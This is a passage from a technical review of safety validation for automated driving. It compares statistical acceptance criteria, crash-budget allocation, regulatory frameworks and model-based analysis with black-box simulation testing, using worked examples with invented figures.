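The third objection is that the annex takes the three probabilities from field data, as if they were the same for every system. An automated driving system partly determines which situations the car encounters. Putze and colleagues mention a system that prefers motorway routes, or one that works only in traffic jams, either of which will have a truck ahead more often than an average car. If the share of dangerous moments in the invented case were 10 per cent instead of 5, the permitted rate would halve, and 1.5 million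 kilometres without an interruption would give only 78 per cent confidence.

Their corrected formula is a sum over all combinations of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Each probability now depends on everything before it. The result is a conservative upper limit, because the sum counts a case twice if two combinations occur together. If the limit is too high to be useful, the developer can subtract the overlaps, but this requires estimating more probabilities. A further factor restricts the sum to injuries of a given severity.

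The correction makes validation more laborious because every number in the sum depends on the system and needs either its own evidence or a justification for not having it. Putze and colleagues do not say how to obtain these numbers. They also assume that harm arises only from combinations the developer has identified, so the sum does not give an upper bound on harm from scenarios nobody has thought of.

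### Ten ways to drive less

Test distances this long are expensive for driver assistance and infeasible for higher levels of automation. Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, which funded the work, reviewed ways to shorten these distances. They rated each approach on whether its effect can be calculated, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing before developers can use it, and how much developers must know about the system's internals. They describe the ratings as subjective.

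| Approach | How it reduces the distance | Ready to use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Allows for hazardous behaviour that does no harm | Yes | Overlooked dependencies |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Estimates the trigger and the response to it separately | Depends on the split | Figures from older systems may not transfer |
| Redundancy | Tests independent channels separately | Yes | Shared weaknesses; needs full knowledge of the system |
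| Lower certainty | Accepts a lower confidence level or safety factor | Yes | Hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates the data continuously | Yes | Loses its guarantee if set up wrongly |
| Bayesian statistics | Uses knowledge from earlier systems | Depends on that knowledge | No accepted way to express it in numbers |
| High-yield routes | Drives more where failures are likely | No | No proven way to correct for the choice of routes |
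| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Partly | Depends on how engineers measure "near" |
| Virtual field testing | Replays old recordings through a new system | No | Recordings may not suit new sensors |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests chosen scenarios and weights them by frequency | Partly | No accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

The factorisation from the annex is the first entry in the table. The table also includes lower certainty, although Betschinske and colleagues found no publication that recommends it and warn that others may see an unjustified reduction as negligence.

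Two of the statistical methods shorten testing less than they seem to. Sequential testing lets the developer continue after an event without starting again. But at 99 per cent confidence, its shortest possible test is shorter than the ordinary one only if the developer accepts a more than 92 per cent chance of rejecting a good system. Bayesian statistics starts from an assumption about the likely failure rate and updates it with test data. One widely used starting assumption would cut the test in the invented case from 1.5 million to about 960,000 kilometres, but only because it gives low failure rates more weight before the test begins. With a neutral assumption, the distance would remain 1.5 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues advise against favouring low failure rates in this way until there is a standard method for justifying the assumption.

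They find extreme value analysis very promising. Engineers record how close the car comes to the hazardous behaviour on each occasion, fit a statistical distribution to the closest cases and extrapolate to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. In studies of recorded traffic, the method predicted collision rates that agreed with accident statistics and needed far less driving than the standard test, though the results depended heavily on the measure of closeness.

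For the stopped-car pattern, the number of missed frames per approach would be an obvious measure, since an approach with 15 misses is closer to the limit of 19 than one with three. But the extrapolation assumes that serious failures are more extreme versions of mild ones. This assumption would be false for a detector that usually misses a few frames but occasionally fails to recognise a type of trailer at all, and the mild cases would not reveal the problem.

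None of the ten approaches is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none can completely replace field testing. They expect scenario-based testing to shape future practice. But even if researchers solve its open problems, developers would still need data from real roads to check that their scenarios cover what happens there. They consider research on the precursors of hazardous behaviour particularly important because engineers also learn from it how the system works internally.

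### Separating the trigger from the response

One way of using precursors is already in the standard. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proposed it in an analysis of emergency braking, and ISO adopted it in an annex. A car can miss an object only if there is one, so the rate of the hazardous behaviour is

R = (rate of the trigger) × P(hazardous behaviour | trigger)

Engineers can estimate the two factors from different data. If the estimates have error probabilities of α₁ and α₂, the confidence in the product is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂).

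In the invented case, the trigger is an approach to a stopped car. Suppose engineers count 500 approaches in 5,000 kilometres of normal driving. The true rate is then below about 0.11 per kilometre, with 97.5 per cent confidence. To stay within two interruptions per million kilometres, the automated car may interrupt its braking in no more than 1.8 of every 100,000 approaches. Showing this with 97.5 per cent confidence takes about 203,000 approaches without an interruption. Together, the two estimates give an overall confidence of at least 95 per cent.

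This is more than the 150,000 approaches in the simple calculation, which assumed that the rate of approaches was known. However, only the 5,000 kilometres used to estimate the rate have to represent normal driving. The approaches themselves can come from other recordings with a realistic mix of conditions.

Other researchers have used the same idea for false alarms in emergency braking. Their trigger is a false prediction of a collision. These predictions occur much more often than false braking because further logic suppresses most of them. Betschinske and colleagues report that the saving largely depends on reusing recordings from earlier vehicles to estimate how many false predictions get through that logic. The developer must show that the new system makes the same kinds of false predictions on the old recordings as on new ones, and there is no established method for showing this.

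Czarnecki and Kuwajima regard the work of Vaicenavicius and colleagues as the closest to their own. Vaicenavicius and colleagues analyse detection errors statistically but do not identify which sequences of errors are dangerous. The two approaches are complementary because a hazardous error pattern precisely defines the event to count in the statistical calculation.

### Dividing the crash budget

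A safety case needs such calculations for every scenario and every part of the car. Salay and colleagues, who introduced hazardous misperception patterns, designed a template for the perception part of the argument. The template connects the system's safety requirements to the detector's performance requirements. Czarnecki and Kuwajima extend it to components of any kind and add the levels above them, up to the whole vehicle.

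The developer starts with a limit on the vehicle's crash rate and divides it step by step. The limits for the individual scenarios and a reserve for overlooked ones must together not exceed the vehicle's limit. For each scenario, the developer multiplies three numbers: how often the scenario occurs, how often the hazardous behaviour pattern occurs in it, and how likely a crash is when it does. The high-level scenario model, which combines the driving policy with the car's motion, supports the claim that a crash in the scenario is impossible without the behaviour pattern. Next, the developer divides the permitted rate of the behaviour pattern among the vehicle's systems and their components. Backward reasoning through the software supports the claim that the detector can cause the behaviour pattern only by producing its own hazardous error pattern. The developer can therefore limit the rate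 of the error pattern instead, and divides this limit among the conditions in which the detector works.

Here is such a division with invented figures, in crashes per 100 million kilometres:

| Budget to divide | Shares |
|---|---|
| Whole vehicle: 10 | Approaches to a stopped car 2; all other known scenarios 6; reserve for overlooked scenarios 2 |
| Approaches to a stopped car: 2 | Braking interruptions 1.5; other behaviours, including overlooked ones 0.5 |
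| Braking interruptions: 1.5 | Driving automation system 1; brakes and other vehicle systems 0.5 |
| Driving automation system: 1 | Sensor and detector 0.8; tracker, planner and the rest 0.2 |
| Sensor and detector: 0.8 | Clear day 0.1; clear night 0.2; fog 0.5 |

If the car approaches a stopped car once every 10 kilometres, it does so 10 million times in 100 million kilometres. If 2 per cent of these approaches take place in fog, the detector may produce its hazardous pattern in at most one of every 400,000 foggy approaches. The detector's supplier can test against this limit without having the rest of the car. But the supplier would need about 1.2 million foggy approaches without the pattern to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector meets the limit. Clear days would require 240 million approaches.

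These numbers result mainly from the cautious assumption that the pattern always leads to a crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima set this probability to 1 because they find it difficult to establish the true value. As a result, the template treats even the many harmless sequences in the simple pattern as crashes. If the developer could show that only 5 per cent of the pattern's occurrences lead to a crash, the requirement for fog would relax to one in 20,000 approaches, and 60,000 approaches would be enough for the test. Replacing the simple count with the exact pattern would have a similar effect. Choosing a simple pattern can therefore add much more testing effort than it saves engineers.

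In the template, the steps that divide the budget are deductive, so their conclusions are true if their premises are. Conclusions drawn from samples, such as a detector's measured rate in fog, appear only at the ends of the branches, next to the evidence for them, so a reviewer who doubts the fog figure can see which claims depend on it.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima list several simplifications that a real safety case would have to remove. The template counts all crashes alike, so the developer has to repeat the division for each severity class. It covers only driving inside the operational design domain, although a car must also recognise when it has left the domain and react safely. It leaves out the human driver of an assisted car. It also has no branch for simultaneous failures, so the developer must add one if the car relies on redundant sensors.

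### How large the reserve should be

The reserve is the weakest part of this argument, because it covers crashes in scenarios missing from the developer's list. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest using established scenario catalogues to estimate it. Comparing the list with a catalogue can reveal gaps, but it does not show how often cars meet situations that no catalogue contains.

Betschinske and colleagues mention a method by Hauer and colleagues for calculating the probability that a type of scenario with a given frequency is still missing from a set of driving recordings. If a type occurs once per million kilometres on average and independently of earlier occurrences, the probability that it is missing is 37 per cent after a million kilometres of recordings and 5 per cent after three million. The calculation covers one type at a time. If a thousand different types each occur once per 100 million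 kilometres, the car meets one of them every 100,000 kilometres on average, and about 990 of the thousand will still be missing after a million kilometres.

The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once to estimate the total still unseen. Suppose engineers sort all the crash-relevant situations in a million kilometres of driving into types and find five that occurred only once. They can then expect about five situations of unseen types in the next million kilometres, or 500 in 100 million. With a reserve of two crashes over that distance, the car may crash in at most one of every 250 such situations.

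The evidence for this second figure would be how the car behaves when it first meets a type of situation. About 750 first encounters without a crash would support the figure with 95 per cent confidence, if those encounters resembled the ones still to come. They probably would not, since test fleets meet the common types first and the rare ones later. The count of unseen types also depends on how finely the engineers sort situations. If they treat a mattress and a sofa on the road as separate types, more types will have occurred only once, which raises the estimate.

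Researchers have also developed measures of how completely a set of scenarios covers an operational design domain, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published value for how much coverage is enough. They add that more driving does not always help, because a fleet that never drives in winter will not discover winter scenarios.

The most direct evidence for the size of the reserve is distance driven without a crash in an unlisted scenario. A reserve of two crashes per 100 million kilometres requires about 150 million such kilometres, which only a large fleet can cover, and only after release. Field monitoring under clause 13 could supply these data, but they apply only to the software that drove the distance. An update can create new hazardous behaviour, as Waymo's release of August 2025 did with school buses. Before release, a developer can support the size of the reserve with estimates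 like these but cannot confirm it.

### ISO/TS 5083 and the UN rules

Two newer documents deal with the whole safety argument for an automated vehicle. One, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the design, testing and operation of level 3 and level 4 systems. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard, and it replaced a technical report from 2020. It includes objectives and requirements for defining risk acceptance criteria, deriving safety requirements from them and validating the system, and it describes a layered safety case. The contents list in ISO's preview places quantitative criteria and the calculation of collision rates among the example solutions, separately from the requirements. The numbers therefore appear to be a recommended way of meeting the requirements rather than a requirement themselves, as in ISO 21448.

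Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of the specification in which about as much road testing is appropriate for level 3 systems as for current level 2 systems. They object that this does not follow from the usual calculation, which gives unfeasible test distances for higher levels. The specification was published in April 2025, and ISO has listed it for revision since December 2025.

The legal requirements come from separate regulations. The UN regulation for automated lane keeping, an earlier and narrower set of rules, already requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. Putze and colleagues note that Germany's ordinance on autonomous driving accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as proof of a state-of-the-art safety assessment. A purely qualitative judgement could therefore be enough for this part of the approval.

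On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 applies in countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation that countries without such approvals, such as the United States, can use. The new framework excludes driver assistance (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so level 2 cars still need other rules.

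The proposal for the parallel regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), has four main requirements. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning organised procedures for safety throughout the vehicle's life. It must test the vehicle virtually, on tracks and on real roads. It must document a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report on them.

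These rules rely more on the manufacturer's argument than on fixed pass/fail tests, as a co-chair of the group that drafted them explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise found that the January draft sets no single performance figure that every vehicle has to reach. Manufacturers have to argue from evidence that the residual risk is not unreasonable. Dividing the crash budget could be part of that argument, but so could other methods.

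UN Regulation 185 requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This resembles the principle of being at least as good as what exists, except that the comparison is with a good driver rather than an average one. Accident statistics do not record which drivers were competent and careful, so a manufacturer cannot take an acceptance criterion directly from them. In a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom asked for manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this level. The proposal would allow different approaches, such as a model of a reference driver or a description of the behaviour expected of one.

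Two manufacturers could therefore derive different limits from the same sentence. Erz's 2026 dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, lists how to derive quantitative acceptance criteria systematically as a task for future research. The guidance meant to help authorities interpret the UN rules was still under revision in September 2026, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

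## Model-based analysis compared with black-box simulation testing

Engineers can also look for dangerous errors without modelling the software, by running the real software in a simulator, varying its inputs and watching for crashes. This is called black-box testing because the tester needs no knowledge of the system's internals. Czarnecki and Kuwajima discuss it as the alternative to MoSAFE, but they also used simulation to check their own model.

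### Three aims and how a search serves them

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any input that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failure, which requires a probability model of the inputs. Failure probability estimation calculates how often the system fails.

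Random sampling could serve all three aims if crashes were common, but when they are rare it needs a very large number of runs. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing an intersection with noisy measurements of one other vehicle. When that vehicle came from the same road as the car, they needed 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions, or about 688,000 runs per collision. This case and three easier ones together took three weeks on a computer cluster.

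A falsification search scores every run, for example by the smallest distance between the vehicles, and changes the inputs to lower the score. A genetic algorithm does this by combining the inputs of two runs that came close to a crash.

For an immature system, a graded set of tests may be enough to find failures. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in 14 common traffic situations. They simulated 33 to 99 cases of each situation, ran every case three times and counted a single collision as a failure. Autoware failed in eight situations. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79 per cent of cases. The software received the true position of every road user, so the detector caused none of these collisions.

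Large numbers of simulated crashes can be misleading. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) reviewed the results of several search tools in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. Other simulated vehicles caused 151 of the 192 accidents generated by one tool, AV-Fuzzer. Another tool, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect the car's driving.

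For the second aim, adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a program to choose which errors to add at each moment of a drive. The program gets a higher reward for more probable errors and a penalty if the drive ends without a collision. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the planner of a commercial automated truck. In their scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the errors shift the car's perceived position.

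In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never hit the car. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the runs with the smallest distances, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. These nine are more informative because the errors behind them were far more probable. Their average log-probability was −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, and each unit of difference changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7. Adaptive stress testing is designed to find likely failures, but in this trial it mainly found unlikely ones and tended to repeat a single pattern. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes converging on one failure as a general drawback of falsification.

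Neither percentage is the truck's crash rate, because both methods choose errors to cause crashes. The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, which puts an upper limit of 0.15 per cent on the crash rate at 95 per cent confidence, under the assumed errors.

To estimate a probability from deliberately dangerous runs, engineers can use importance sampling. They make dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then give each crash a smaller weight:

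P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x)

The sum is over the crashes in n runs, p(x) is the probability of the run's events in real traffic, and q(x) is their probability in the simulation. Suppose a reckless merge occurs in one real trip in 10,000, and the simulation raises this to one run in ten. Each crash after such a merge then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 runs contain 20 of these crashes, the estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash in 50,000 trips.

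Liu and colleagues used this method to estimate Autoware's crash rate. They simulated about 3,500 laps of a city route in 936 hours and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. *TeraSim* (2025) had earlier reported an estimate from the same simulation platform of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Autoware's estimated rate fell by only about a quarter, and the ratio halved mainly because the human rate used for comparison rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

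*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the probability can also achieve the other two aims, because the search finds failures along the way and the tester can rank them by likelihood. Subset simulation, another way to reach rare crashes, splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a probability of one in a million becomes six steps of one in ten, each closer to a collision. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, practitioners already use such techniques and see the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as the main obstacle.

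### How far to trust the simulator

A crash rate from simulation depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave. Liu and colleagues checked the realism of their simulation by simulating traffic with human drivers only. This produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types was similar to Ann Arbor's. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

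The simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones do, but this agreement does not show that they react realistically to Autoware, which drives differently from a person. Autoware overreacted in 81 per cent of the tests in which a car cut in, and on the city route it stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going. Statistics on human drivers cannot show how often people would run into a vehicle that stops like this.

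*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors for Autonomous Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (2026) criticises existing crash simulations for unrealistic behaviour, motion and mixes of events. Before a real collision, people usually notice the danger and try to avoid it, but many simulations leave out this response and let the other vehicle drive into the tested car. The paper's simulator, CrashSim, retrieves information from real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses it to guide a learned model of how several road users move.

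Sensors are the other weak point. Both Autoware estimates bypass the cameras and the detector, so they do not account for missed detections. A full test needs artificial sensor data, which developers can produce with computer graphics or neural rendering, where a neural network generates images of a scene. Newer world models learn from data to predict how a scene will continue. Liu and colleagues name two Nvidia products, Omniverse and Cosmos, as possible extensions of their method. They expect world models to help simulate human behaviour over longer periods, but consider both problems unsolved.

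Hazardous error patterns are particularly difficult to assess with generated images. If a detector misses a car in 24 generated frames in a row, engineers have to find out whether a real camera would have produced similar frames. It is not enough for the frames to look realistic to a person, because an artefact that persists from frame to frame could create the pattern, and images that are too clean could hide it.

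Liu and colleagues also combined simulation with a real vehicle. A Lincoln running Autoware drove alone on a test track while the software received the positions of simulated cars. The test used real vehicle dynamics but still bypassed perception. They observed a variety of crashes, as in the pure simulation. In one, a simulated car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed but did not avoid the crash.

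### Methods between the two

Testers can make simulation less of a black box by adding errors at an interface inside the software, as Warner and colleagues did between perception and planning. They assumed the truck's sensor errors instead of measuring them, using random position errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance in the direction of travel. They treated this as the worst the perception system may produce, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

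That conclusion does not follow if real errors persist, because the errors were assumed to vary randomly from one moment to the next. The chance that 50 independent errors in a row all exceed one standard deviation in the same direction is about 1 in 10^40. A badly calibrated sensor could produce such a series on every drive and never exceed the limit by much. The limit therefore has to cover both the size and duration of errors, as a hazardous error pattern does.

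Warner and colleagues also grouped the error sequences that had caused collisions and reconstructed three typical ones, which caused collisions again when replayed. Errors in the direction of travel mattered more than sideways errors. Engineers can learn what to fix from these sequences, much as they can from a derived error pattern, but the sequences are examples, whereas a derived pattern is meant to contain every dangerous sequence.

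A perception error model replaces the sensor and detector with a description of their errors. The planner receives the true state of the world plus an error drawn from the model. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument from research on emergency braking that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if such a model reproduces the main features of the errors and their probabilities.

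Yan and colleagues model missed detections with a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame. If a detector misses 10 per cent of frames on average, and a miss is followed by another miss nine times out of ten, it will miss at least 24 frames in a row in about one in 27 approaches of 56 frames. A perception error model with the same average but independent misses would almost never produce such a run, so it would be useless for modelling long runs of misses.

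Engineers can also calculate with such a model instead of only sampling from it. Yan and colleagues derive a condition under which the average squared deviation from the intended driving stays bounded despite misses and measurement noise. A companion paper by Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, adds a bounded sensor bias as a third type of error. A bounded average does not rule out a collision, because a single large deviation may be enough to cause one. Their controller may also use different settings during a miss, which requires detecting that perception is failing, and a car that fails to detect an obstacle usually has no warning of this.

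According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, Dreossi and colleagues proposed a falsification method that treats the neural network separately. They first run the conventional software with perfect perception to narrow down the positions and speeds that matter in a scenario. Next, they generate images that match these values and that the network misreads. Finally, they use a search tool to look for a sequence of these images that makes the car crash. The method divides the system at the same place as MoSAFE and yields actual images on which the network fails. It produces a list of dangerous sequences, but it does not give an upper limit on how often they occur or show that the list is complete.

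### The check on a real driving stack

Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested their analysis of the stopped-car scenario on WISE-ADS, a complete driving system that runs on a 2015 Lincoln. The system has a neural-network lidar detector, a Kalman filter tracker, a rule-based behaviour planner and separate software for the path and the speed. They connected it to a simulator with a detailed model of the car's motion. Earlier test-track drives had shown that the simulated braking closely resembled the real car's.

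They first adapted the model to this car, using simulation experiments to set the braking limits, the acceleration, the gap to the stopped car and the reaction delays. The adapted model predicted that the car could tolerate seven missed frames at the start of the approach. If the tracker is already following the stopped car, it can bridge another nine, so up to 16 consecutive misses should be safe.

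They then intercepted the messages between the detector and the tracker and removed the stopped car from a series of consecutive frames. The series began at the moment that the model had identified as the most dangerous. They ran each length 100 times:

| Consecutive missed frames | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 | Longest series predicted to be safe; not among the simulated lengths |
| 23 | No collisions |
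| 24 | Collisions in 17 per cent of runs |
| 27 | Collisions in all runs |

They also simulated 25 and 26 frames. All 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, or 54 seconds each.

The prediction was seven frames too strict, mainly because the model assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can while it does not see the obstacle, whereas in the simulator it accelerated more gently. In the basic stopped-car example, which uses different settings, holding the speed instead of accelerating lengthens the permissible interruption by about ten frames. The error is on the safe side, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima intended.

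The check was narrower than the claim it supports, covering only one scenario with one unbroken series of misses at one point in the approach. Czarnecki and Kuwajima left out scattered misses because their theorem implies that these are never worse than an unbroken series. They also used the model to identify the most dangerous moment, so these runs would not have revealed whether the real software was more vulnerable at another moment.

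In their safety case, Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the simulated threshold instead of the derived one. They limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames and state that this limits the probability of a collision. But the model guarantees safety only up to 16 misses. For 17 to 23 misses, the evidence is the 100 simulation runs at 23 frames. None of them ended in a collision, but at 95 per cent confidence the collision rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. This part of the bound relies on sampling, as in black-box testing.

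The gap may be small in practice. Suppose 3 per cent of approaches with 17 to 23 misses end in a collision, and such approaches are twice as common as those with 24 or more. The crash budget already counts every approach with 24 or more misses as a crash, so these collisions would add 6 per cent to it, which a developer could include in the calculation.

Alternatively, the developer could set the limit at 17 misses and keep the derived bound. Misses would reach this limit more often than a limit of 24, and how much more often depends on how they cluster. With the persistent misses in the Markov example, an unbroken run of 17 is about 2.4 times as likely as one of 24. If misses were independent, with the same average rate of 10 per cent, 17 or more in 56 frames would be over 100,000 times as likely as 24 or more, but would still occur in only about one approach in 48,000. The derived limit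 also depends partly on samples, because Czarnecki and Kuwajima calibrated the model in simulation.

### The argument over guarantees

Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that model-based analysis can give stronger guarantees than black-box testing because it examines the model exhaustively. A scenario model with adjustable speeds, distances and error sequences represents a very large number of individual drives. The guarantees apply to the real car only if four premises are true.

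The model must contain every behaviour that matters. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware at a small roundabout and found that when another car edged into its path, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only at certain relative positions of the two cars. A model of the planner's intended behaviour would not have contained this error. Autoware's code is public, but the error was found in simulated traffic, and the developers then fixed it.

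Czarnecki and Kuwajima would answer that developers must check conventional code against the model under ISO 26262, and then validate the model with targeted simulation. This answer is convincing for a short rule, such as keeping a track alive, but less so for a large planner. Still, reading the design can make a simulation search unnecessary. Liu and colleagues traced the stop at the green light to prediction software that ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, so an engineer who built a model from the documentation could have found it without simulation.

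The analysis must also cover all parameter values. Basic mechanics is enough to do this for one car braking towards another. Czarnecki and Kuwajima concede that complicated vehicle dynamics or road users may require sampling instead, which would remove the guarantee. Even in the simple case, their general claim about scattered interruptions needs a published proof.

Black-box testing can also provide some guarantees. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that gives a failure probability with a stated error and confidence after a finite number of samples, and a developer can include this figure in a safety case. This guarantee allows some failures and depends on the assumed probabilities of the inputs, whereas the guarantee from model-based analysis excludes every collision that the model can represent, however improbable.

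Both methods have trouble with software that behaves inconsistently. Testers usually assume that a car which passes a hard test will also pass an easier one. Li and colleagues call this property rationality, and most of the eight open driving systems they tested lacked it or a related kind of consistency. The problem also affects the check on WISE-ADS, because Czarnecki and Kuwajima simulated 23 missed frames but not 17 to 22, assuming that fewer misses cannot be worse. This is true in the model but is a further assumption for real software. Testing it would take 600 runs, 100 at each of the six lengths, which could be done in nine hours.

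The pattern must also be necessary for a crash, meaning that no crash occurs without it. In the trial with the commercial truck, collisions occurred even though the truck perceived the other vehicle throughout, with only its position inaccurate. A pattern that counts missed detections would have classified all of these drives as safe.

Engineers can respond by adding patterns for other errors, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima do for the speed estimate, but they still need a way to discover which errors they have forgotten. A black-box search is well suited to this. Engineers can use it to look for a crash in which the detector misses fewer than 24 frames. One such crash disproves the claim that the pattern is necessary. Finding none is weaker evidence, but it is more convincing after a targeted search than after the same number of random drives.

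The last premise is that engineers can test each component separately against its own limit. This lets suppliers work independently, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima also expect it to allow more thorough testing for the same budget. But a car's reactions affect the images its detector receives next. If the car fails to brake, the obstacle grows faster in the image than it does in a recording of a normal approach. The detector may recover sooner because the obstacle is closer, or it may do worse because its training data contains few such images.

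Recordings of approaches at different speeds and braking levels reduce this problem. A smaller number of simulations with the complete system can then show whether the separately measured rates still apply. One reason to do both is that the number of failures in Miao and colleagues' trial of corrected perception depended on the steering controller.

### How much testing a model saves

Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that exploring error sequences without a model would probably have taken "orders of magnitude more simulation runs", but they did not run such a search on WISE-ADS to compare.

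A calculation supports the estimate for purely random testing. If a tester decided by coin toss whether to remove the stopped car from each of the 56 frames, 24 misses in a row would occur about once in a million runs. At 54 seconds per run, a million runs would take about 20 months.

A tester could instead simulate only the sequences in which the misses form one unbroken series. There are 1,596 of these in 56 frames, and running each once would take about 24 hours. Czarnecki and Kuwajima needed 7.5 hours, not counting the work of building and calibrating the model. A search that learns from near misses might need even fewer runs. Model-based analysis therefore has a very large advantage over testing random sequences, but a much smaller one over testing by someone who already suspects that unbroken series are the most dangerous. That suspicion is itself a simple form of model-based reasoning,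 and the tester would need the theorem to justify trying nothing else.

A fair comparison would test both methods on the same driving system and scenarios, with the same budget, including modelling hours, and count the distinct weaknesses each found. The review by Li and colleagues comes closest, but it compares ways of choosing tests and does not include MoSAFE. Its figures come from different systems and simulators, so they cannot be used to rank the methods by the effort they require.

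In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) favour combining the two approaches. They use the mechanics of braking and acceleration to calculate the hardest situation that a car can still handle, and then run the real software in it. Because the situation can be handled, any failure is attributable to the car. They found major defects this way in four open driving systems, including Autoware and Apollo. The model is used to choose good tests and does not have to describe the software.

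### Dividing the work

The choice of method depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Which errors can cause a crash in a simple scenario? | Model-based analysis |
| Does the real software behave like the model? | Simulation with injected errors |
| Which failures occur with many road users or a complex planner? | Black-box search |
| How often does the detector produce a dangerous pattern? | Recorded drives, sorted by conditions |
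| How often does the whole car crash? | Importance sampling in calibrated traffic |
| Is the simulator realistic? | Test track and field data |

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also recommend combining the methods. They follow a layered approach in which each more realistic test checks the assumptions of the cheaper one before it. Simulation checks the model, test-track drives check the simulation, and driving on public roads reveals missing scenarios and provides data on how often conditions occur.

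Model-based analysis of the components requires the manufacturer's design documents, so an outside tester has fewer options. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla on the track, attaching only a precise satellite positioning device to it. A robotic platform carried a dummy car or a dummy child into the Tesla's path, and the car passed all ten tests. Ten tests are far too few to estimate a crash rate, but they show that a third party can examine a commercial car without the manufacturer's help.

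In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this independence to argue for black-box testing. They also argue that the SOTIF standard covers only the vehicle and neglects its effect on surrounding traffic. One of their examples, a car that brakes hard and is hit from behind, is a poor one because ISO 21448 illustrates its own hazard analysis with a rear-end collision caused by unneeded braking. Their criticism of the evidence required is stronger, because the standard does not call for an estimate of the crash rate in realistic traffic, which their method produces.

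For finding unknown scenarios, simulated traffic has the advantage that nobody has to think of them beforehand. The roundabout problem arose from the movements of ordinary simulated cars. But the tester still has to supply the roads and the kinds of road user. CARLA, a widely used simulator, has only two roundabouts in its ten built-in maps, according to Li and colleagues, so randomly chosen routes there would seldom include one.

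Model-based analysis helps with unknown causes within a known scenario, because a limit of 24 missed frames applies whether the detector misses the car because of fog or an unfamiliar trailer. It does not discover new kinds of scenario. Neither model-based analysis nor simulation testing can show how often a car will meet something that is missing from the model, the simulator and the recordings. Betschinske and colleagues found that developers still need to drive on real roads to learn this.

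## Systems whose internal signals cannot be read

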